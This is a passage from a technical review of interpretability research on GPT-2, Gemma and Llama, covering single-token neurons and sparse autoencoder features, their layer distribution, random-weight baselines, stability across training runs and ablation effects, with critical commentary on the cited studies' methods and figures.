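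The most common kind among them is the unigram neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most unigram neurons are in layers 0 and 1. To sort the neurons into kinds, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which asks a yes-or-no question about every token, such as whether it contains a digit. A neuron's score on a test is the share of its variance that the answers account for:

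$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(v \mid y=1)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 if the answer is yes, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with $y = 1$. Suppose a hypothetical neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on one word, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on everything else. If the word makes up one token in 1,000, the neuron scores 0.69. If the word is ten times rarer, the score falls to 0.20, because small fluctuations on the other tokens account for most of the variance. The tests therefore find neurons for common words more easily than for rare ones.

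The embedding already identifies the token, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it doesn't hold all the information the model needs about that token, and that these neurons provide an "extended" embedding with more capacity. When such a neuron activates on its token, it adds its output weights to the residual stream, so later layers receive both the embedding and this addition. GPT-2 may especially need this because it uses the same matrix for input and output. The row for " left" has to represent the word when it is the current token and also help predict it as the next token, so training can't adjust the two roles separately.

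Many unigram neurons have near duplicates that respond to the same word. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, since one neuron with doubled output weights could apparently have the same effect as two. They list several possible reasons. Training penalizes the squares of the weights, so two output weights of 1 incur a smaller penalty than a single weight of 2, although the second neuron's input weights are penalized too. The duplicates could also be left over from earlier in training. Or they might respond to the same common word but to different rare inputs, or have independent errors that partly cancel when the model adds their outputs. Very few of the neurons have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as evidence for the last two explanations. Some duplicates also respond differently to variants of a word, for example when the same letters occur inside a longer word.

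Other neurons depend on the token before the current one. Gurnee and colleagues found the first of these by accident, when they noticed a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They then repeated their tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more, most often in layers 4 to 6. The MLP processes each position separately, so these neurons must rely on an attention head to copy information from the previous position. They also complicate ablation experiments, because if a researcher removes a word's unigram neuron, information about that word may still reach later layers through a neuron at the next position.

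Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied how universal neurons develop during training in five copies of GPT-2 Small, each saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the full run). The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%, and more than 80% of those in one saved version were still universal in the next. Most had therefore formed before the first save, so the study can't show when or in what order they appeared.

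Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the first layer's universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same in any deeper layer. This fits the idea of an extended embedding that all later layers use, but they didn't separate single-word neurons from other universal ones, and any change in the first layer can grow as it passes through the rest of the network. Their finding that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect needs replication, because it would mean that GPT-2 Small works almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons.

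### What "layer 0" means in the census of GPT-2

Sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single word seem to be even more concentrated in the first layers. Cho and colleagues use a strict rule that requires one complete word to dominate a feature's strongest activations. By this rule, GPT-2 Small has 364 single-token features, and 331 of them (91%) come from the autoencoder for layer 0. One responds to " triangle" and is active on about one token in 11,000. Its top activations include "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular".

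Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that layer 0 encodes token identity before attention moves information between positions. But the autoencoder gets its input before layer 0's attention heads and MLP have run. Joseph Bloom, who trained the autoencoders and released them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), explains in the comments that "layer 0 is just the embeddings" and that layer 1 comes after the first block. The configuration on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page gives the same location.

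The 331 features describe the embedding table, not anything the model computes. Their concentration there is unsurprising, because each input to this autoencoder is the sum of a token's row and a position's row, so every feature must respond to tokens, to positions or to a mixture of the two. The small number of features that pass, 331 of 24,576, still needs explaining.

Part of the answer is that only complete words count, not fragments. The autoencoder also has only about half as many features as GPT-2 has tokens, and a fifth of those features are never active. It uses 12 features on average to rebuild one vector, so tokens must share most of their features. A feature for "positioning" on Neuronpedia may be an example of this sharing. Its decoder vector scores 3.19 for " positioning", 2.93 for " positioned", 1.43 for " situated" and 1.39 for " aligned".

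### Comparing GPT-2 with larger models

The corresponding numbers for Google's Gemma models come from the autoencoders that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released in *Gemma Scope*. These appear to follow the other layer-numbering convention, in which each autoencoder gets its input after the numbered layer has run. If so, Gemma's layer 0 corresponds to GPT-2's layer 1, where the strict rule finds 17 features instead of 331.

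The counting methods differ too. For GPT-2, Cho and colleagues counted features by their activations. For the other models in this table, they compared decoder vectors with token embeddings:

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 331 | 82 | 76 | 280 |
| 1 | 17 | 156 | 105 | 328 |
| 2 | 4 | 157 | 134 | 295 |
| 3 | 3 | 149 | 133 | 292 |
| 4 | 2 | 141 | 157 | 290 |
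| 5 | 2 | 134 | 150 | 248 |
| All later layers | 5 | 1,807 | 3,004 | 1,139 |
| Total | 364 | 2,626 | 3,759 | 2,872 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that single-token features concentrate at layer 0 in GPT-2 but spread over layers 0 to 4 in Gemma. However, the method used for Gemma can select at most 1% of a layer's features, so it could not have found a peak like GPT-2's. Layers 1 and 2 of Gemma-2-2B are close to that limit. The number of selected features then declines slowly to a low of 51 at layer 19 and rises to 101 at the last layer. The first six of the model's 26 layers contain 31% of the selected features, compared with 23% if they were spread evenly.

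Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence that word features are concentrated in the early layers of larger models. The first six of its 32 layers contain 1,733 of the 2,872 features, or 60%. Layer 1 reaches the 1% limit exactly, so the real concentration may be stronger. These counts don't show whether the pattern holds in models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, falling from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. They caution that three models can't establish a trend. The 1.48% is also the count from all 12 layers divided by the number of features in one layer. As a share of all GPT-2 features, it is 0.12%. The 0.47% can't have been calculated the same way from the counts in the table, because layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B alone would contribute 0.50%. Dividing the table's totals by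 all the features in each model gives 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.55% for Gemma-2-9B, which is hardly a decline. The 1% limit may hide a real difference, but the reported fall to less than a third depends on the method of counting.

The autoencoders also became smaller relative to the models. GPT-2's has 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, while those for the two Gemma models have about 7 and 5. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that the prevalence grows roughly with the 0.3 power of the autoencoder's width. On that basis, narrower autoencoders alone would reduce GPT-2's 1.48% to about 0.94% and 0.83% for the two Gemma models. This leaves most of the reported drop unexplained, but GPT-2's figure comes almost entirely from the embeddings, so only the two Gemma models can be compared with each other.

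### Which words have their own feature

In GPT-2's layer 0 autoencoder, moderately common words are the most likely to have a single-token feature. Cho and colleagues ranked tokens by frequency and compared the single-token features with the others:

| Frequency rank of the top token | Single-token features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 (most common) | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
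| Below 10,000 (rarest) | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Of the 364 features in GPT-2 Small, 138 respond to proper nouns, 87 to common verbs, 76 to concrete nouns, 41 to adjectives and 22 to function words such as prepositions. Among the 26,594 features that Cho and colleagues pool from all six of their models, however, 52% respond to ordinary nouns and only 8% to proper nouns.

One proposed explanation is that moderately common words are frequent enough to get their own features, while rare words share features. On this account, the most common words need fewer single-word features because the model can represent them with features that depend on context. Context-dependent features can't be the reason in GPT-2's layer 0 autoencoder, since its input contains no context.

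The detection rule may be responsible instead. A feature fails the rule if its second-highest activation is less than 30% below its highest. If the list of activations can contain the same word more than once, the rule will mostly exclude features for common words, because repeated occurrences of the word fill the top of the list with almost equal values. A feature for a word that occurs only a few times is less likely to be excluded this way.

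### How similar the decoder vectors are

Cho and colleagues also asked whether single-token features lie close together. In GPT-2's layer 0 autoencoder, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of single-token decoder vectors is 0.103, which is 4.7 times the average of 0.022 for the other features. Both averages are small. They correspond to angles of about 84 and 89 degrees, and unrelated directions would be at 90.

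Some of the similarity probably comes from how the features were selected. The decoder vectors of single-token features resemble token embeddings, and all the selected tokens begin with a space, which may make their embeddings more similar. When the tokens don't have to be complete words, the ratio is 3.4.

A second measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors varies in. It uses the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours. The more directions the set varies in, the faster the number of neighbours grows with distance. The estimate is 60 for single-token features and 118 for the others. However, such estimates tend to be too low for small samples, and there are only 331 single-token features, compared with more than 20,000 others.

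### The change across the first layer

The features before layer 0 of GPT-2 look very different from those after it. Cho and colleagues searched the layer 1 autoencoder for a counterpart to each layer 0 feature, meaning a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They found none for 86.8% of them, compared with only 16% between layers 1 and 2.

They confirmed the change by comparing whole sets of decoder vectors. For each autoencoder, they took the 50 directions along which its decoder vectors vary most and measured the angles between these and the corresponding 50 for the next layer's autoencoder. The average cosine is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. In GPT-2, it is 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 between each later pair of adjacent layers.

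To interpret 0.26, one needs to know what chance would give. For two random sets of 50 directions in $d$ dimensions, the average cosine is approximately

$$\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{50}{d}},$$

which is 0.22 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The main directions before and after the first layer are thus almost as different as two random sets would be.

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), an earlier version of the census, describes this change as consistent with a boundary between token identity and "compositional processing". But the first layer isn't necessarily replacing information about words with information about context, because a layer can also write the same information in new directions, as unigram neurons do. Bloom's training statistics suggest that layer 0 writes a great deal. The autoencoders before and after it use similar numbers of features per token (12 and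 15), but the total strength of those features is about nine times as large after the layer. After layer 0, the embedding is a small part of the sum, so the autoencoder mostly has to rebuild what the layer added.

Single-token features persist from one autoencoder to the next better than other features do. Their similarity to features in the next autoencoder is 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Features for names are especially persistent. Cho and colleagues give "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott" as examples that keep their meaning from layer 5 to layer 6. The strict rule finds only two single-token features in each of those layers, so it must miss at least one of these three. The drop from 331 features to 17 may therefore overstate how much of the model's information about individual words the autoencoders stop capturing.

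The main directions change more gradually in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2. The average cosine between the main directions is 0.23 from layer 0 to layer 1, then stays between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next few layers. The value expected by chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is about 0.13. If Gemma's layer 0 autoencoder gets its input after the layer has run, these figures come from a later stage than GPT-2's, so they can't be used to confirm that a model's first layer causes a sudden change.

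### Features for position

A few features in GPT-2's layer 0 autoencoder respond to a token's position, regardless of which token it is. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, a short research note from 2024, describes how two researchers found them. They added each token's embedding to each position's embedding and ran the sums through the encoder. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as the feature's score. Only about 50 of the 24,576 features had a substantial score.

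The first few positions in a text have their own features, sometimes several each. Later positions share features with neighbouring positions, whose position embeddings are very similar. Very few features respond to both tokens and positions. The researchers had expected this, because at this point the model has only added the two embeddings together.

They also found that a token feature can appear to respond to unrelated words when it is tested on long passages. The autoencoder was trained on passages of 128 tokens, so longer passages give it position embeddings it wasn't trained on. On these passages, a feature for arrows such as "->" also activates on the fragment "leep". Someone who tested the feature this way might mistakenly call it polysemantic.

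Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to position in layers 0 to 2 of their GPT-2 models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found features in Gemma-2-2B that track position within a sentence or paragraph instead of counting from the beginning of the text. They looked at features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and measured how strongly each one's direction correlates with the distance from the last full stop or line break. The position-tracking features are prominent before layer 10. To compute them, the model has to work out where the sentence began. The paragraph features also ignored line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted only for formatting, so they seem to depend on more than the line-break token.

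### Words in a particular kind of text

Early layers can also distinguish between occurrences of the same word. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found features that respond to one token in one kind of text. One of their autoencoders has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing, for example, makes the model more likely to predict "denominator" or "theorem".

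Larger autoencoders divide the contexts more finely. An autoencoder with 512 features has one for "the" in mathematical text in general. One with 16,384 has a feature for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word, and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". In the small autoencoder, some features are active on every occurrence of a token, such as the " P" at the start of " Pattern". Bricken and colleagues believe that these merge several more specific features, because a larger autoencoder has many " P" features for different contexts. Their autoencoders can separate a token's contexts because they get their input after attention has run, unlike GPT-2's layer 0 autoencoder.

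Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows how the first layer of GPT-2 Small can respond to the kind of text. Six of its 12 attention heads spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text, and their weights depend only weakly on which tokens are there. Each weight is a factor for the position times a factor for the token, divided by a total over all positions. That total would normally make every weight depend on the whole text. But because these heads average over many tokens, the total changes little from one text to another, so Gibson measured it on one sample text and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined contribution to neuron $j$ is then approximately

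$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, c_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed number for the token there. For each neuron, one can now calculate from the model's weights which tokens push it up and which push it down, without searching a large corpus for examples.

Gibson used this approximation to find more than a hundred neurons that are sensitive to the surrounding text. Neuron 704 distinguishes British from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "programme" and "BBC" raise its activation, while "color", "program" and "Texas" lower it. Other neurons respond to astronomy (508), religion (1710) and computer code (1498). In a test on 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution. It is less accurate on text with an unusual proportion of very common words, and it underestimates the contribution to the religion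 neuron on a passage from the Bible.

Gibson always used "the" as the current token in these calculations, so they show what the surrounding text contributes but not whether a neuron also depends on a particular word. A neuron could easily depend on both, because it adds the contributions from the current token and the context before applying its nonlinear function. If the token and the context each contribute 2 and the neuron has an offset of −3, the sum is −1 when only one of them is present and 1 when both are. Such a neuron would respond to one word in one kind of text, and it could do so in the model's first layer.

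## What comes from the model and what from the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's feature for " told" might correspond to something the language model uses, or it might exist mainly because " told" is common in the autoencoder's training text and a feature for it is an easy way to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Why common tokens get features

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, favour the second explanation. They argue that an activation vector mostly resembles the vector the model produces for the current token alone, even in deep layers, and that a small number of tokens and short phrases dominate the training text. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, about 2,000 short token sequences can be more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. An autoencoder is trained to minimize its average error, and features for individual tokens reduce that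 error most because they reconstruct the common cases precisely.

To test the claim about similarity, they took the vector at the end of each of 38,000 prompts and compared it with the vectors the model produces from only a start-of-text marker and one token. In every layer, the closest match was the prompt's own last token (or a variant with different capitals or spacing) more than 20% of the time. This held even in Google's Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 possible tokens. The vector therefore strongly reflects the last token in every layer, although another token's vector was often closer. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens alone usually give a good approximation of the full vector. A longer post by the same researchers, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, cautions that the model predicts text less well from these approximations, even though the vectors are similar.

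Dooms and Wilhelm tested the claim about frequency by running single tokens through Bloom's autoencoders for layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors of more common tokens more accurately and with fewer features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in artificial data, where the true features are known. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 directions active at a time. The most common direction was active in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance. But the TopK version recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three 7% to 9%, almost all among the most frequent. These percentages may not carry over to token features, because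 the directions in this data were independent of each other, whereas in real text exactly one token occupies each position.

### Why the counts differ so much

In the layer 8 autoencoder, 76% of the features are active on at least one lone token. For 39% of those features, the lone token that activated the feature most strongly correctly predicted what activates it in ordinary text, and for 66% at least one of the lone tokens did. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

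The 76% is less striking than it seems. GPT-2 has about twice as many tokens as the autoencoder has features, so if each lone token activated only ten features, the average feature would respond to about 20 tokens. The estimate of 35% to 45% is more informative, but still far above the 1.48% that Cho and colleagues report for GPT-2 (0.12% as a share of the features in all layers).

The contrast is sharpest in layer 8, where both groups studied the same autoencoder. Under the strict rule, that autoencoder has one single-token feature. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features by hand and assigned nine of them to single tokens, including "told", "recipe" and "example". Four more each respond to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

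| Measure | What counts | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, all layers of GPT-2 Small | One complete word dominates the top activations, with a gap of at least 0.3 | 0.12% |
| Loosest version of that rule | The same with a gap of 0.15 and a purity of 0.4, fragments included | 4.4% |
| Estimate by Dooms and Wilhelm | The feature mainly rebuilds common single tokens | 35–45% |
| Hand labels, layer 8 | A reader assigns the feature to one token | 43% (9 of 21) |
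| Lone-token test, layer 8 | At least one lone token activates the feature | 76% |

The gap condition is probably the main reason for the difference, since it tends to exclude features for common words such as " told". Loosening the thresholds raises the strict rule's share only to 4.4%, so strict thresholds aren't the main reason.

The lone-token test has the opposite weakness. It accepts fragments and features shared by several tokens, and it doesn't check what else activates a feature. A feature for verbs of speaking would pass because " told" activates it.

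*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses a measure between these extremes, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and text, 30% to 78% of the features that seemed most related to reasoning had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B, the average share reached 71% on one dataset. Features that depend heavily on a few tokens are therefore common well beyond the early layers, though features for exactly one word may not be.

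### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the autoencoder the token's identity for free, so that it doesn't need to spend features on it. They add a table with one learned vector $T_t$ for each vocabulary entry $t$. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + T_t,$$

where $t$ is the current token. The encoder stays the same. Each table entry starts as half of the vector that the model produces for that token alone, and training then adjusts it.

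In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, autoencoders with a table needed about 25% fewer active features than ordinary autoencoders for the same reconstruction quality. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary autoencoders' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The table also helped in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where replacing layer 12 activations with the reconstruction increased prediction loss by 4.5% with a table and 7.6% without one, though both autoencoders had little training.

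The remaining features responded much less to individual tokens, with fewer than 5% strongly active on any token by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each autoencoder for complexity without knowing which autoencoder they came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK autoencoders and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU ones. These samples are small, and the ReLU version's table was mistakenly left at its starting values.

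The table also has drawbacks. With it, between 10% and 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10 were never active, in some cases twice as many as without it. The table also triples the size of the autoencoders in these tests, because it adds 50,257 vectors to the 24,576 in the encoder and decoder combined.

These results confirm that token identity makes up a large part of the activations, and show that the number of token features depends on the autoencoder's design. But they don't show that the original token features were artefacts, because the table would replace a token feature whether or not the model uses the feature's direction.

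### Networks with random weights

If single-token features reflect something a model learned, an untrained model shouldn't have them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version they kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else, and in another they randomized the embeddings too. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that " left", for example, had no consistent embedding.

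A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, but only the control scored close to chance.

Many of the random networks' features respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature activates on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. In trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer, as features come to depend on more than the current token. In the random networks, the entropy is generally lower, and the features don't become more complex with depth.

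Single-token features can therefore arise without any learning in the model. Each occurrence of " left" starts from the same vector, and random layers still produce equal outputs from equal inputs, so the vectors for " left" remain recognizable. These features reflect information that is present in the activations, but finding one in an early layer doesn't show that training put it there. The rise in entropy with depth is better evidence of what the model has learned.

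### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. In one baseline, the decoder is frozen at its random starting values while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's directions stay random and only its thresholds and the decoder learn. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder can change, but each of its vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

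The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is how accurately a single feature distinguishes kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures how well one can change a single fact, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
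|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Over three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. No single baseline comes close on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is a little too strong.

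The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting vector can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a random starting vector, so a soft-frozen feature could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the embedding of " left". Cho and colleagues require a similarity of only 0.2 to detect single-token features from decoder vectors.

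The frozen encoder matters more for token-level features. Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, although random directions determined when those features were active. They tested only middle and later layers, but the effect should be stronger before layer 0. Suppose a feature has a random direction, and each of GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings is scored by its dot product with that direction. If the feature's threshold falls between the two highest scores, the feature responds only to the top-scoring token, leaving aside position embeddings. A label naming that token would be perfectly accurate even though the direction is arbitrary. Selective activation is therefore weak evidence that a feature's direction matters to the model.

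### Retraining the autoencoder

A feature that depends on the autoencoder's random starting values should disappear when researchers train another autoencoder from different ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

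Unlike the label scores, this test distinguishes trained models from models with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although many labels still scored well.

The stable features include ones for single words, while the unstable ones are mostly about spelling, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. Removing a set of stable features from the reconstruction did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones.

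But the unstable features together occupy roughly the same region of the activation space in every run, and a smaller one than the stable features do, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 true features in a single plane. Autoencoders consistently found the plane but divided it into different features each time. Something similar could happen with word fragments. The region would come from the model, but its division into a "Tor" feature and a "Tro" feature would depend on the run.

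Features were less stable in early layers than in later ones in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, so a single autoencoder is least reliable where token-level features are most common. Stability also depended on the kind of autoencoder. With about 60 active features per token, 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder, 3.4% in a JumpReLU one and 10% in a TopK one. The ReLU autoencoder was more stable than the TopK one but explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

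### Removing single-token features

Even a stable feature might represent information that the model never uses. Cho and colleagues tested this by ablation. Wherever a feature with decoder vector $w$ has an activation $f > 0$, they replace the residual stream vector $x$ with $x - f w$ and run the remaining layers. They then record how the final logit $z$ of the feature's token $t$ changes:

$$\Delta = z_{\mathrm{ablated}}(t) - z_{\mathrm{clean}}(t).$$

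They average this over all active positions in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and skip features with fewer than five such positions. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so when they remove the " left" feature at the word " left", $\Delta$ is the change in the score for a second " left" immediately afterwards. The test measures whether the feature contributes to that score, but doesn't measure whether the model still handles the word correctly.

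For comparison, the researchers removed five control features for each single-token feature. The controls come from the same autoencoder, aren't single-token features, and have a similar average strength when active. The researchers measured both kinds at the same positions. Removing a control that is inactive there changes nothing, so matching the average strength may not make the comparison fully fair.

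The token's logit fell significantly more for single-token features than for controls in 178 of 208 layer conditions, after correction for the number of tests. A layer condition is one layer of one combination of model and autoencoder. Of the other 30 conditions, 24 come from Gemma-3-1B. "Still readable" in the table is explained below.

| Model and autoencoder | Layers with a significant fall | Median change in logit | Still readable |
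|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

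Most of these effects are consistent but tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about 0.24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median change lowers them by 31%.

Some of the fall could occur because Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder vectors resemble the token's embedding. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same matrix for input and output, so subtracting such a vector directly lowers the token's score, even if no later layer uses the feature. The researchers therefore also compared the single-token features with control features whose decoder vectors were as similar as possible to the same embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers.

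But close matches were hard to find. Across the four Llama layers tested, the controls' similarity to the embedding was still typically lower than the single-token features' by about 0.5 or more. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing single-token features lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for the controls. With better matches, even less of the effect might be specific to single-token features.

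The effect of removing a feature also depends on its depth. With Gemma Scope in Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowers the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Late in the model, few layers remain between the removed feature and the output. Early removals instead disturb the layers that follow. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens in every later layer and found about seven times as much total disturbance from removals in the first quarter as from those in the last, and 16 times as much with BatchTopK.

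Part of this contrast comes from the number of later layers. A layer in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the totals are sums over later layers, equal disturbance in each later layer would produce a ratio of about nine. The effect on the output doesn't grow with depth in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall is 0.76 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.32 in the last, with the largest fall in layer 1.

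### Differences between autoencoder families

Cho and colleagues argue that the autoencoder's family matters more than the model's size. They compare Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (the converted autoencoders for Llama), and a set of BatchTopK autoencoders from an independent developer. By their count, single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope as in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope.

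The 46-fold ratio seems to rest on very few features. The 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B is 23 features out of 16,384, and a single feature out of 32,768 for Llama would give a ratio of exactly 46. The count also uses the activation rule, which works badly on Llama Scope. Detecting features from decoder vectors instead gives shares of 0.55% and 0.27%, a twofold difference. This second method's 1% limit could hide a larger gap, but little evidence supports a factor of 46.

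The other reported contrast is in what Cho and colleagues call recovery, shown in the last column of the table above. They remove a feature, immediately apply the logit lens in the same layer, and check whether the token's rank is still within twice its original value. A token that ranked 10th, for example, passes if it falls no lower than 20th. The token passes for 62% to 71% of features with Gemma Scope on the Gemma-2 models, but for 96% to 98% with Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features carry the same information. The name "recovery" is misleading, because the rank is checked before any later layer could restore it.

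Another possible explanation, besides redundancy, is that Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices. The researchers select features that resemble the input embedding, but the logit lens uses the output matrix, so removing such a feature may barely change the lens's results. The final logits support this interpretation. If the features were redundant, removing them should have little effect on the output, yet the median effect in Llama-3.1-8B is by far the largest in the table. Gemma-3-1B is another exception, with a figure of 91% when Gemma Scope is used.

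Comparing the families also means comparing models, because none of the combinations pairs Llama Scope with a Gemma model or Gemma Scope with Llama. Cho and colleagues therefore give more weight to comparisons within one model. They found 627 cases in which Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK autoencoders both had a feature for the same token in the same layer of the same Gemma model. Removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers almost twice as much as removing the Gemma Scope feature. It also lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope. But recovery, the measure that separates Llama Scope from the other families, was nearly the same for these two, at 68% and 66%.

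The BatchTopK autoencoders have twice as many features as Gemma Scope and were trained differently. To isolate the effect of the activation function, the researchers compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of equal size in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a JumpReLU feature lowered the token's rank by 311 places, compared with 200 for a TopK feature. Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU but had the smaller effect in the first comparison, so the researchers conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences. However, TopK and BatchTopK are different methods, and the second comparison covers only one layer and 142 pairs of features.

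Which type of autoencoder has the larger effect depends on the measure. TopK autoencoders with 25 active features lowered the token's logit by 0.152 on average, and JumpReLU autoencoders lowered it by about 0.04.

The clearest within-model evidence comes from changing only the number of active features in the TopK autoencoders:

| Active features per token | Average change in logit |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
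| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

The model, layer and number of available features are the same throughout, yet the effect varies fourfold. With only 25 features to rebuild a vector, the autoencoder has to put more of the token's information into one of them. A feature's apparent importance therefore depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides the activations. JumpReLU autoencoders showed no such trend.

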